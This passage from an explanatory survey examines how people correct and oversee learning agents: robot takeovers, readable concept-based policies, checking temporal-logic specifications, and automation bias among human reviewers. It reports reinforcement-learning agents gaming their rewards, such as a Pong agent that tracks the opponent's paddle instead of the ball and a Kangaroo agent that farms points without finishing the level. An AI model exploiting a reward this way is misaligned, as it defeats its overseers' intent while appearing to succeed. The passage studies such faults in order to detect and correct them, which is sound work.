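Here ε_N is the lowest average error that any one model of the chosen type can achieve on the situations collected during training, and *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. A kart that has drifted a little can soon return to the middle, so *u* is small and the errors grow only in proportion to *T*. If one wrong action ruins the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, adds that the bound depends on the model being able to learn the right actions in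 the situations it visits, and doesn't guarantee good performance from limited data.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. In each round, a human player supplied the steering for one lap of about 1,000 images. After 15 rounds, the kart never fell off. With plain imitation, extra laps did not help because they were too similar.

In a second test, on a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a distance. A model trained only on the expert's own play therefore had no examples of how to get past an obstacle it was right up against, and it often got stuck there. DAgger collected examples of that situation, and its models learned to get free.

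The expert labels one situation at a time, and retraining on those labels makes the corrections last. The expert doesn't have to notice any mistakes, because they label every situation the model visited. This takes a lot of labelling, roughly 15,000 images by the time the kart stopped falling.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

People also find it hard to label actions that they aren't carrying out. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues point out in *HG-DAgger* (2018) that drivers rely on feeling how the car responds. When the model is driving, the person's steering has no effect, so they don't get this feedback. If control switches at random between the person and the model, the steering seems to lag, and the person may overcorrect.

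In this version, the model drives until the person sees it getting into danger and takes over. The person keeps full control until the car is safe, then returns control to the model. The system records the person's actions only during these takeovers and adds them to the training data.

Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In the final test, the model trained by plain imitation left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger model left the road once and had one collision, and the model trained with takeovers did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too short to establish much, but results from a larger set of simulated drives also favored training with takeovers.

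Takeovers reduce labelling, but they require the person to notice problems quickly. Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where people can't recognise and react to danger in time. A mistake that the person misses adds nothing to the training data.

The robot can instead ask for help. *Physical AI* describes ThriftyDAgger, a system that requests a human takeover when several versions of its model disagree or when it estimates that it is unlikely to finish the task. This approach has the same weakness as ranking concepts by uncertainty, since a robot that is confident but wrong won't ask.

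### Combining takeovers with trial and error

A robot that only imitates what a person does when taking over control can't easily become better than that person. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from a numerical reward which ones lead to success. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined imitation of takeovers with reinforcement learning in HIL-SERL, a system that trains robot arms directly on physical tasks.

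An operator first steers the arm by hand to produce about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, from which a classifier learns to recognise a finished task. The operator also records 20 to 30 demonstrations. The robot then practises, earning a reward only when the classifier detects success, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or into trouble. The system stores these takeovers with the demonstrations and draws half of each training batch from that collection, so the operator's actions make up a larger share of the training batches than of the practice time.

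For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained other policies by imitation with takeovers, using the same number of practice runs and aiming for a similar number of takeovers. They tested each policy 100 times. Five of the twelve tasks give an idea of the range:

| Task | Training time | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip a cable into place | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% |
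| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard, two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt, two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

All twelve policies succeeded in every test, and training them took just under 24 hours in total. They finished their tasks in 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for imitation, because the system gives more weight to rewards that arrive sooner. A perfect score over 100 trials is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The researchers varied the starting positions by only a few centimetres on most tasks, and they didn't test the policies in cluttered or unfamiliar surroundings.

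How much the takeovers helped depended on the task. When Luo and colleagues gave the robot 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never completed the dashboard task. Even without takeovers, it flipped an object in a pan every time, a movement so quick that a person could hardly correct it midway.

The paper reports that the share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of training, but it does not give the number of takeovers. It credits three of its four authors with running the experiments, so the operators were probably the researchers.

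Later work tries to reduce the operator's workload. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses software for some of the interventions. Across five tasks with a real robot arm, it reports 57% less human intervention than HIL-SERL and an 8.6% improvement in average success. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu (2026) removes the person from the practice stage, arguing that fatigue, delays and cost limit how much supervision people can provide.

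### How good are people's takeovers?

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recruited eight people who already knew how to control robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it learned by Luo and colleagues' method. To judge the participants' takeovers of the arm, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task to estimate how far the robot was from finishing.

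By this measure, many takeovers were poor. About 30% left the robot further from its goal than before. The person's action was better than the robot's own in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant. However, the reference policy may underrate some corrections. If it has learned to grasp an object from the left, it can score a good grasp from the right too low.

These figures help explain why reinforcement learning made better use of takeovers than imitation did. Imitation copies bad corrections along with good ones, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning can learn from later rewards that a correction was bad.

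Participants tended to take over after the robot's progress had stalled for a while, when its action was hardly worse than usual. The mistake that caused the stall had often come earlier, so the recorded takeover shows how to recover from the mistake but not how to avoid it. According to the paper, participants were watching for failure or insufficient progress. If they were told to do this, that may partly explain when they took over.

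Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, also called Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for actions that a person took during a takeover, which encourages it to explore similar actions. Reinforcement learning passes credit for a reward back to the steps that led to it, so a simple version of this bonus would also credit the mistake that prompted the takeover, and the robot could learn to make such mistakes. To prevent this, the system keeps a second estimate of each action's value that ignores the bonus, and uses only that estimate to pass credit back.

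Four participants then supervised six learning methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best, and HIL-SERL's method failed to learn in the time allowed, which was 8,000 steps for one task and 12,000 for the other. Luo and colleagues had used between 18,000 and 108,000 steps on the tasks where they relied on takeovers. The simulated tasks were simpler, but HIL-SERL might still have caught up with more steps, so the result mainly shows that Q-OIL learns faster.

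A single operator supplied the corrections on real robots. In one task, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. With Q-OIL, it succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts after the operator had taken over 17 times. With the best rival method, it never succeeded, even after 36 takeovers. In a second task, pouring coffee beans, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the rival in three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

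Beginners supervised the robots in part of a study by Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*. Their system doesn't hand over control completely. It executes a mixture of the two actions,

action = (1 − α) × (person's action) + α × (robot's action),

where α rises when the two actions point the same way and the robot is in familiar territory, and falls when the person pushes harder. Smith and colleagues first had two of the authors supply the corrections. On two real tasks, putting away a can and scooping almonds, the resulting policies succeeded at least 30 percentage points more often than policies trained with full takeovers.

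The researchers then recruited 14 people with little or no experience of robot arms. Blending still beat full takeovers in three of four comparisons, but both methods improved the robot less when the beginners gave the corrections than when the researchers did. Part of the gap may come from the equipment, because on these tasks the researchers used a virtual-reality controller and the beginners used a 3D mouse. Even so, results from researchers who operate their own robots probably overstate what a new user would achieve.

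Few studies use outside operators, and those that do rarely show how many errors people miss. Each takeover changes what happens next, so no two operators face the same sequence of events. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) avoids this problem by using a simulated tunnel-exploring robot that follows a recorded route with planned failures until the operator steps in. Everyone therefore sees the same failure, and researchers can measure how long each person takes to respond.

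### Finding a fault by reading the policy

All these methods rely on an operator seeing the robot go wrong. If an agent behaves well for a bad reason, the operator sees nothing to correct.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024) found such a case in Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. Their agents, called SCoBots, work in stages that a person can read. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and colour. The second computes relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these values, and the researchers then convert the network into a decision tree.

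The agent scored 17.2 points on average, above the human reference score of 14.6 (the maximum is 21, and random play scores −20.7). But its tree showed that it chose its moves by comparing the height of its own paddle with that of its opponent's paddle, and largely ignored the ball.

This worked because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball. In 100,000 frames of play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on screen, so the paddle may have been the more reliable guide.

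To confirm the fault, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play. Ordinary neural networks trained on the game's images failed in the same way. Saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that these networks used all the relevant objects. The maps showed which objects influenced the networks' decisions, but not that the networks relied on the opponent to track the ball.

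Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent corrected the fault. The new agent could play whether or not the opponent was visible. It scored 17.5 in the ordinary game, almost the same as before, so no one could have detected the fault or its repair from the usual score.

Watching the paddle works well against an opponent that always follows the ball, so the fault matters only if conditions change, as with the leaves in the parrot photographs.

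Deleting concepts can also remove something useful. In a boxing game, Delfosse and colleagues' agent scored 97 without human guidance and 69 after they removed the concepts they considered unimportant. The guided agent had also been converted to a decision tree, which may account for some of the loss.

### Correcting what the agent is rewarded for

Sometimes an agent does exactly what its reward encourages, and the reward is at fault. Because SCoBots compute readable relations, a person can use the same relations to write an additional reward:

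extra reward = α₁*g*₁ + α₂*g*₂ + … + αₖ*g*ₖ.

Each *g* is the current value of a relation, and each α sets how strongly the agent should seek it or, if negative, avoid it. In Pong, *g* could be the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the ball, with α = −0.1. The agent then loses 3 points when the ball is 30 pixels away and 1 point when it is 10 pixels away, which encourages it to stay level with the ball. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward of this kind, an untrained agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,200.

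They used the same approach in Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor to rescue her child. Punching monkeys earns points, and an agent can earn more by staying at the bottom and punching them than by climbing. The unguided agent did this and scored about 2,800, close to the human reference of 3,035, without ever completing the level. With an extra reward for moving towards the child, the agent completed the level every time and scored about 4,050.

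The code for this correction rewards the agent for moving left on some floors and right on others, with a smaller reward for climbing. In effect, the researchers wrote the route through the level into the reward, so the same reward could send the kangaroo the wrong way in a level with a different layout.

An extra reward can also introduce a new fault. In a skiing game, the researchers wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they rewarded it based on its distance from them. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there. Adding a reward for speed fixed this, and the final agent scored −6,530, compared with −23,004 without guidance and −4,336 for the human reference. The researchers noticed this fault because it was obvious, but they might have missed a subtler one.

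In all these games, the people who built the system also chose the corrections. They knew the games, could code new rewards and could retrain the agent if an idea failed. The Blackjack players in Furby and colleagues' study were outsiders, but they changed concept values for single hands and couldn't alter the policy.

The agents also had unusually accurate information, because the software read the objects' positions almost perfectly from the game's memory. When Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects at random and blurred the positions by a few pixels, performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. But they tested only the neural-network versions, not the decision trees that people would read. Some environments also can't be fully described by a list of objects. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the agent also needs to know the layout of the maze.

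### What each kind of correction asks of a person

An operator who takes over has to anticipate problems and respond within seconds, but doesn't have to explain anything. Taking over suits skills that people can demonstrate more easily than describe. Few people could write rules for threading a belt over two pulleys, and a list of objects and distances would probably leave out how the belt bends.

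Someone who reads a policy can take their time and can find a fault before it causes harm. But they must recognise which of the policy's reasons are suspicious, which gets harder as the tree grows. Checking a whole policy against a specification is harder still. The change in Pong took one deletion, but the agent then needed almost six hours of training. If a robot arm is about to hit something, only taking control of it is fast enough.

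The corrections also differ in how broadly they apply. A takeover provides examples from one stretch of behaviour, and its wider effect depends on what the model learns from them. Deleting a concept or changing a reward affects every situation the agent meets, so one deletion could fix the whole Pong policy and one badly chosen reward stopped the skier completely.

A developer can both read the policy before release to look for shortcuts and keep an operator on hand during practice. After either kind of correction, the agent has to run again from the start, ideally in altered conditions such as Pong with the opponent hidden.

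## How much can a reviewer read and check?

A person can understand every word of a specification and still approve something harmful. The specification for the nature-reserve camera is "never shut down within five minutes of seeing a bird of prey". Almost anyone can understand it, and most people can also predict what it implies in a given case, such as that the camera breaks the rule if it sees a hawk at 3:00 and shuts down at 3:04. It is harder to judge whether the specification permits anything unwanted. This one does, because a camera that stays off all day never sees a bird of prey and so never breaks the rule.

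Judging is hardest because the reviewer has to think of the test cases. One counterexample, a behaviour that obeys the specification but that nobody wants, is enough to reject a specification, but the reviewer can approve it only if they are sure that none exists. If an agent can stay put or move in one of four directions, a 30-step task has 5³⁰ possible sequences of moves, or about 9 × 10²⁰. Nobody can check those one by one, so the reviewer has to reason about whole groups of behaviours or guess which ones to try.

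People can usually read simple rules accurately, but they make more mistakes when questions require more reasoning. In *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), people read short rules for loan and fraud decisions, and 92% to 100% of their answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) describes an earlier study in which students on a course about formal specifications were right 89% of the time about what symbols meant, 79% about logical implications and 63% about operations that the specification left incomplete.

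### A specification in plain words

Siu and colleagues tested judgement directly, using signal temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true of changing quantities and when. Its two main operators are G[a,b], which means "at every moment from a to b", and F[a,b], which means "at some moment from a to b".

Suppose an agent moves around a grid. It wins if it reaches a goal within 30 steps without ever coming within one space of a red player, and the red players stand still. Its specification is

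F[0,30](at goal) ∧ G[0,10](distance to red > 1).

The specification requires the agent to reach the goal within the first 30 steps and to stay more than one space from every red player for the first 10. An agent that kept its distance for 10 steps, came within one space of a red player at step 15 and reached the goal at step 25 would satisfy the specification but lose the game. Changing the 10 to 30 fixes this, but a reader can translate both requirements correctly without noticing the problem.

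Formulas that software learns from data can be much harder to read. Siu and colleagues quote one that holds if either *z* stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and *v*_y stays at or above 3.31 from 473 to 490, or *z* does not stay below 1.69 and *y* is below 10.54 at some moment from 473 to 491. They reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed such specifications were interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

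### Can people tell whether a specification is safe?

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 people, some from the general public and some from research groups that work on formal specifications. Each person saw 30 combinations of a map and a specification for a game of capture the flag. For each combination, they had to decide whether the specification was valid (every plan that met it would win), whether no plan could meet it, or whether it allowed the agent's team to lose.

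They were right 45% of the time. Random guessing among the three answers would have scored 33%, but answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

The errors leaned towards approval. Participants judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, but they were usually wrong about specifications that allowed a loss, and wrongly approving one of those is the more dangerous mistake. Some of this may be ordinary deference to machines, but Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan, which fits the task well.

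Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Participants were also almost as confident when wrong as when right.

Plain-language explanations helped more in *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), where software derived requirements from regulations and then explained them. Among 25 practitioners, mostly software developers, the rate of identifying concerns rose from 40.0% to 59.2% after they saw the explanations. Everyone saw the text without explanations first, so a second look could account for part of the increase. Raising more concerns also doesn't necessarily mean finding more real faults.

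### Building examples before answering

If people stop at the first winning plan, one remedy is to make them explore. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried this with 55 people and the simpler game from the example above. Each person judged ten specifications as valid or invalid. A control group just answered. The others first had to draw paths that met the specification, either three winning paths before answering "valid" or one losing path before answering "invalid". For half of the people who drew paths, software checked whether each path met the specification.

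| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing paths | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing paths roughly doubled the time taken, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. But the study was too small to rule out a benefit. After Hurley and colleagues excluded four people who had been thinking aloud and eight who gave up, about 14 remained in each group, so a real gain of ten points could easily have gone undetected. Four of the eight who gave up were in the control group, and excluding them may have made that group look better than it was.

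All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing. Their scores aren't comparable with the much lower 45% in the earlier study, because these groups had only two answers to choose from.

The paths people drew are more informative than their scores. When a specification was valid, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that met it. When it was invalid, those who answered wrongly were more likely to have done so. They understood the constraints well enough to draw paths that obeyed them, but still approved a specification that also allowed a loss.

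The instructions probably encouraged this. A specification is invalid if even one path that meets it loses, so finding three winning paths doesn't show that it is valid. If 10% of the permitted paths lose, three chosen at random would still all win 73% of the time (0.9³), and people who are trying to win will choose safer ones. One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the specification would stop it.

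### Does expertise help?

Familiarity with formal methods seems to help a little. In Siu and colleagues' study, it correlated weakly with accuracy (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The 13 participants with the most familiarity were very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect, but only seven of their participants had much familiarity.

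*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2023), a study of a related notation called linear temporal logic, found that even researchers who work with such logics made errors similar to those of learners. The most common source of errors was translating English into logic. Reviewers who want to check a policy against a specification must first write the specification, and a policy can pass even if the specification is wrong.

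Siu and colleagues point out that experts seldom check specifications by hand, so they may lack practice at it. A stricter procedure may also matter. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a reviewer experienced in the proof language Lean checked 300 formal specification problems, comparing each part with the problem's description and recording an error only with a test case that exposed it. The review found 21 of the 22 confirmed errors, and an attempt at a formal proof found the other. Nobody knows how many errors both methods missed, and the reviewer was a co-author with no reason to hurry. Still, having to produce a failing case keeps a reviewer from relying on a vague sense that something looks fine or wrong.

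### From gridworlds to real systems

Both temporal logic experiments came from the same laboratory and used small grids with opponents that never moved. Reviewers in practice would have more training, more time, colleagues to debate with and simulators to run. They would also face longer specifications (Siu and colleagues' had 17 to 49 symbols), opponents that move, and goals that are much harder to define than winning a game.

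The task is also somewhat artificial. If a reviewer can state their intention as exactly as "reach the goal within 30 steps and avoid the red players", software can search for counterexamples and nobody has to read the specification. Human judgement is needed for intentions that are difficult to write down, such as "complete the task safely". Hurley and colleagues used the game as a stand-in because reviewers' answers could be scored against a correct one. There is little reason to expect people to do better with vaguer intentions, unless they know the setting well.

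The mix of cases would also differ. Half of Siu and colleagues' specifications were valid, while a competent engineering team might submit mostly good ones. Approving by default would then be right most of the time, but it would still let the few bad specifications through. Siu and colleagues don't apply their 45% figure to professional robot validation, and it shouldn't be used that way. Their results do undermine the assumption that people can check a specification just because every symbol in it has a clear meaning.

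### How many concepts and rules are too many?

Specification complexity had no significant effect on accuracy in either experiment. The evidence on length is clearer for concepts. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) reports a study in which 125 people recruited online looked at photographs of scenes. Most saw a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which ones were present, and then predicted which of four labels the model would give.

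| Concepts listed | Share of the concepts present that people recognised | Median time per photograph | Time per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| 16 | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 32 | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 1.4 seconds |

With longer lists, people spent more time on each photograph but less on each concept, and they missed more. The extra concepts did not help them predict the model's label. The concepts people marked pointed to the right label about 64% of the time at every list length. A comparison group that saw example images instead of concepts was right 60% of the time and took 11.6 seconds per photograph.

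The paper recommends using fewer than 32 concepts, based partly on participants' preferences. When offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and told how many of the model's predictions each would account for, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Recognition dropped most between 8 and 16 concepts, with no distinct change at 32, and nobody had to recognise more than 32.

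By this standard, the 112 attributes in Koh and colleagues' bird model are far too many to check one at a time, since even at 1.4 seconds each they would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph. A reviewer who corrects a model starts from a list that is already filled in, which is probably faster than starting from a blank one but makes a wrong entry easy to overlook. Given these limits, Bogani and colleagues' choice of six concepts looks sensible.

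For rules, the kind of complexity seems to matter more than the amount. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used sets of rules about which foods or medicines suited various aliens, so that people couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer, and each extra term in a rule's conclusion added about two. Each newly defined term, such as a name for "sunny or windy" that later rules refer to, added about six. Repeating a condition across several rules made no significant difference.

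People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out such a combination in full than when they used a name defined on a separate line. This is a drawback for hybrid systems, which use named concepts to keep their rules short. A familiar name like "red breast" may slow readers less than an invented one, but Lage and colleagues didn't test that.

None of these complications significantly reduced accuracy. However, the longest rule set had only ten lines, and participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed. The analysis also covers only 367 of the 900 people recruited, mainly because many of the others failed the practice questions. The results describe people who could already use the rules, and less capable or more hurried readers might well have made more mistakes.

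The type of question people answered about the rules made a bigger difference. In some questions, they had to predict a suitable recommendation. In others, they were given one change to the alien's circumstances and had to say whether the verdict on a recommendation would change. In all six experiments, people were less accurate on these what-if questions than on prediction questions, and took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer. Someone who judges a whole specification is in effect answering a long series of what-if questions, and must also think of the questions.

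### When a visible model hides its mistakes

A model's errors can be harder to catch even when the model is short, clear and easy to predict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model was a linear formula using two or eight features. Some participants saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment.

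People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they were no better at using it. On ordinary apartments, they strayed from its predictions about as much as people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, and most would have done better to accept the predictions unchanged.

The researchers then showed them an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom at $350,000, so its price was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The test statistics imply small differences, about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, but in the opposite direction from what advocates of transparency would expect.

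Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, with the numbers on the screen distracting participants from the odd apartment. Another possibility is that participants anchored on the model's prediction, which they had to guess before giving their own price. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, so for this apartment they would have had a high number in mind.

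The later experiments help distinguish between these explanations. In the third, people estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights disappeared. In the fourth, they didn't have to guess the model's prediction, and the disadvantage returned, so anchoring on that guess can't fully explain it. When a message told people that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, the two groups no longer differed significantly. This fits the overload explanation, but a message that points out the problem would probably help whatever the cause.

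This evidence has limits. The researchers invented the three-bathroom apartment, so it has no true price, although the model's estimate is clearly implausible. All four experiments used the same formula and the same kind of participant, and a radiologist might not be distracted by weights that overwhelm a casual house-hunter.

The study also provides a good argument for transparency. The researchers knew which apartment to invent because they could read the weight the formula gave to bathrooms and see where it would produce errors. Reading the formula helped people who were looking for its errors and had no case to decide, but not people who were working through apartments one after another.

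### Judging behaviours instead of formulas

If thinking of the awkward case is the hard part, software could do that and leave people to say whether the case is acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use this idea to work out a specification that a person has in mind but can't write:

1. The person labels a few example behaviours as acceptable or unacceptable.
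2. The software lists every formula, up to a certain size, that agrees with those labels.
3. It takes two of these formulas and finds a behaviour that one allows and the other forbids.
4. The person labels that behaviour, and the software discards every formula that disagrees with the label.
5. The software repeats steps 3 and 4 until no behaviour separates the remaining formulas.

Suppose a delivery robot follows one of two rules, each written as a formula. The first requires a delivery at some point after every pickup. The second also forbids another pickup before that delivery. The sequence "pick up, pick up, deliver" satisfies only the first rule, so a reviewer who calls the sequence unacceptable eliminates that rule without reading either formula.

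In tests on 36 target specifications, the full method found a correct formula every time, choosing from as many as 5.1 million candidates. It needed an average of 16.2 labels when any sequence of events was possible and 12.5 in simulated settings, such as one with a taxi, including up to ten labels at the start.

This method depends on choosing the behaviours carefully. A version that asked fewer questions often settled on a wrong formula in the simulated settings. It compared its current formula with only three alternatives per round and stopped after a round that produced no question. Roy and Huang tested 135 of these wrong formulas on randomly generated behaviours. Sixty behaviours per formula exposed three of them, and 300 exposed 21. The formulas that escaped detection disagreed with the target on at most 0.2% of random behaviours, so the difference would seldom matter in practice unless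 one of those rare behaviours was dangerous.

A program that knew the target formula answered every question correctly, and no people took part. Roy and Huang leave human users and mistaken labels to future work. Mistakes could be a serious problem, because one wrong label permanently discards the right formula. If a person mislabels 5% of behaviours, the chance of getting 16 labels right is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, so more than half of such sessions would lose the right formula. With 1% of labels wrong, about 15% would. A practical version would have to repeat some questions or tolerate a few contradictions.

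It is an open question whether people can label behaviours that reliably. The nearest evidence comes from a study by Greenman and colleagues, in which participants judged whether a given behaviour satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment, but Greenman's participants had relevant training and only two answers to choose from. Even they had more trouble with behaviours that broke the formula than with ones that satisfied it. People may find it easier to compare a behaviour with what they want, since there is no formula to misread. Roy and Huang describe an earlier system by Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020) that also asks users to assess such behaviours.

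The method's questions can also cover only events that the software records. If "drop" isn't one of them, no question can reveal the difference between a robot that drops every parcel before delivering it and one that handles parcels carefully.

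## Why do reviewers let a machine's errors stand?

A reviewer who can recognise a fault may still approve it. One reason is automation bias, or too little scrutiny of a machine's output. It takes two forms, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission errors and omission errors. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, an x-ray system reports a bone spur, and a radiologist signs the report despite being able to see that the "spur" is a flaw in the image. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine didn't prompt them, such as when the system misses a fracture and the radiologist doesn't look for one.

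Omission errors are a particular risk with readable models, because a list of concepts can lead people to check its entries without asking what is missing. Most experiments study commission errors, which are easier to measure because researchers can plant a wrong answer and count how many people accept it.

### Other reasons for accepting a wrong answer

Reviewers sometimes accept a machine's errors for reasons other than automation bias. People tend to stay close to any answer they have been shown, which psychologists call anchoring, and a colleague's wrong suggestion can have this effect as easily as a machine's. Fatigue makes people less careful late in a shift, with or without a machine's help. Some reviewers don't know the right answer.

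Accepting the machine's answer can also be sensible. Suppose a reviewer working alone would be right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, the model is right on 95%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 23% of cases, and the model will be right in 83% of those disagreements (0.19/0.23). Unless the reviewer has unusually strong evidence about a particular case, the model's answer is more likely to be right. A reviewer who always accepts it will be right 95% of the time but will correct none of the model's errors, so an experiment that included only those errors would count this reviewer's oversight as a total failure.

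Researchers need different comparisons to tell these explanations apart:

| Possible reason for accepting an error | Comparison that tests it |
|---|---|
| Deference to machines | The same wrong answer, labelled as a machine's for some reviewers and as a person's for others |
| Anchoring | A wrong suggestion from a person, compared with no suggestion |
| Fatigue | The same cases early and late in a session, in random order |
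| Lack of knowledge | The same cases without any help |
| Reasonable reliance | Models of different known accuracy, to see whether reviewers accept more from the better ones |

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) compared how two groups of Danish primary care physicians, 372 in total, used a diagnostic signal. One group saw it presented as an AI prediction and the other as the result of a common dipstick test, with the same accuracy. The physicians made decisions about possible urinary tract infections before and after receiving the signal. Any difference in how the two groups weighed it must be due to the label.

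### The same wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) applied this design to wrong answers. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject. A list marked each of the five answers correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. The exercise came with a grade of 5 out of 10, which the researchers randomly attributed to a colleague or an AI grader.

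The grade was always a 5. Some teachers saw the work of a student who had four correct answers and deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. The others saw the work of a student who had one correct answer and deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. Each teacher then entered the grade they thought the work deserved. The outcome was how far that grade was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 alone would be off by 3 points.

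| Error in the suggested grade | Remaining gap, human label | Remaining gap, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the grade was too harsh, the AI label left a gap 22% larger after adjusting for the teachers' subjects, counties and other characteristics. Without the adjustment, the gap was 14% larger. An extra 0.3 points is equivalent to ten more teachers in every hundred leaving the harsh grade untouched instead of correcting it fully.

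The label made no significant difference to lenient grades, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. This result alone therefore doesn't show that teachers treated the two sources equally. A model that combined both scenarios gives better evidence, because in it the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient errors.

Most of the remaining error had nothing to do with AI. Teachers who believed a colleague had set the harsh grade still ended up 1.4 points from the fair one, though they had the marked answers in front of them. Goulas and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, and the grades clustered around the suggested 5. But no group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect teachers' own ideas about grading. Lenient suggestions also left teachers further from the fair grade than harsh ones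 did, whether they were attributed to AI or to a colleague. Many teachers may have been reluctant to give anyone a 2.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou gave a reason why a harsh AI grade would be more persuasive than a harsh colleague's: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." After grading, the teachers rated the grader's ability, sense of responsibility and other qualities. Perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the analysis took one quality at a time and the qualities overlap.

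This explanation is less well supported than the main result. Teachers rated the grader after deciding on a grade, so they may have chosen ratings to fit the decision. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the AI label raised or lowered perceived competence. Its description of the analysis reports an increase in the harsh scenario, but elsewhere it reports that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher in both scenarios, with a smaller difference when the grade was harsh.

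The label's effect on harsh grades was clear among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or described themselves as confident with technology. It was small and not significant among their counterparts. Some of these differences between groups are uncertain, so it would be premature to choose reviewers by age or degree. But the results give a reason not to assume that people who are comfortable with technology will check it more carefully.

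Each teacher judged one exercise, in a survey that typically took seven minutes and earned a charity 50 cents. Teachers grading their own students might take more care, or they might take less if they had many scripts to mark in a short time.

### Effort, early errors, pay and attitudes

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied several possible influences besides the label, with 2,784 people recruited online. Participants saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and had to say whether the figure was correct. An AI had supposedly extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. They used the first three tables to create an impression of the AI and measured performance on the other seven, where four figures were wrong.

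| Condition | Effect on the last seven tables |
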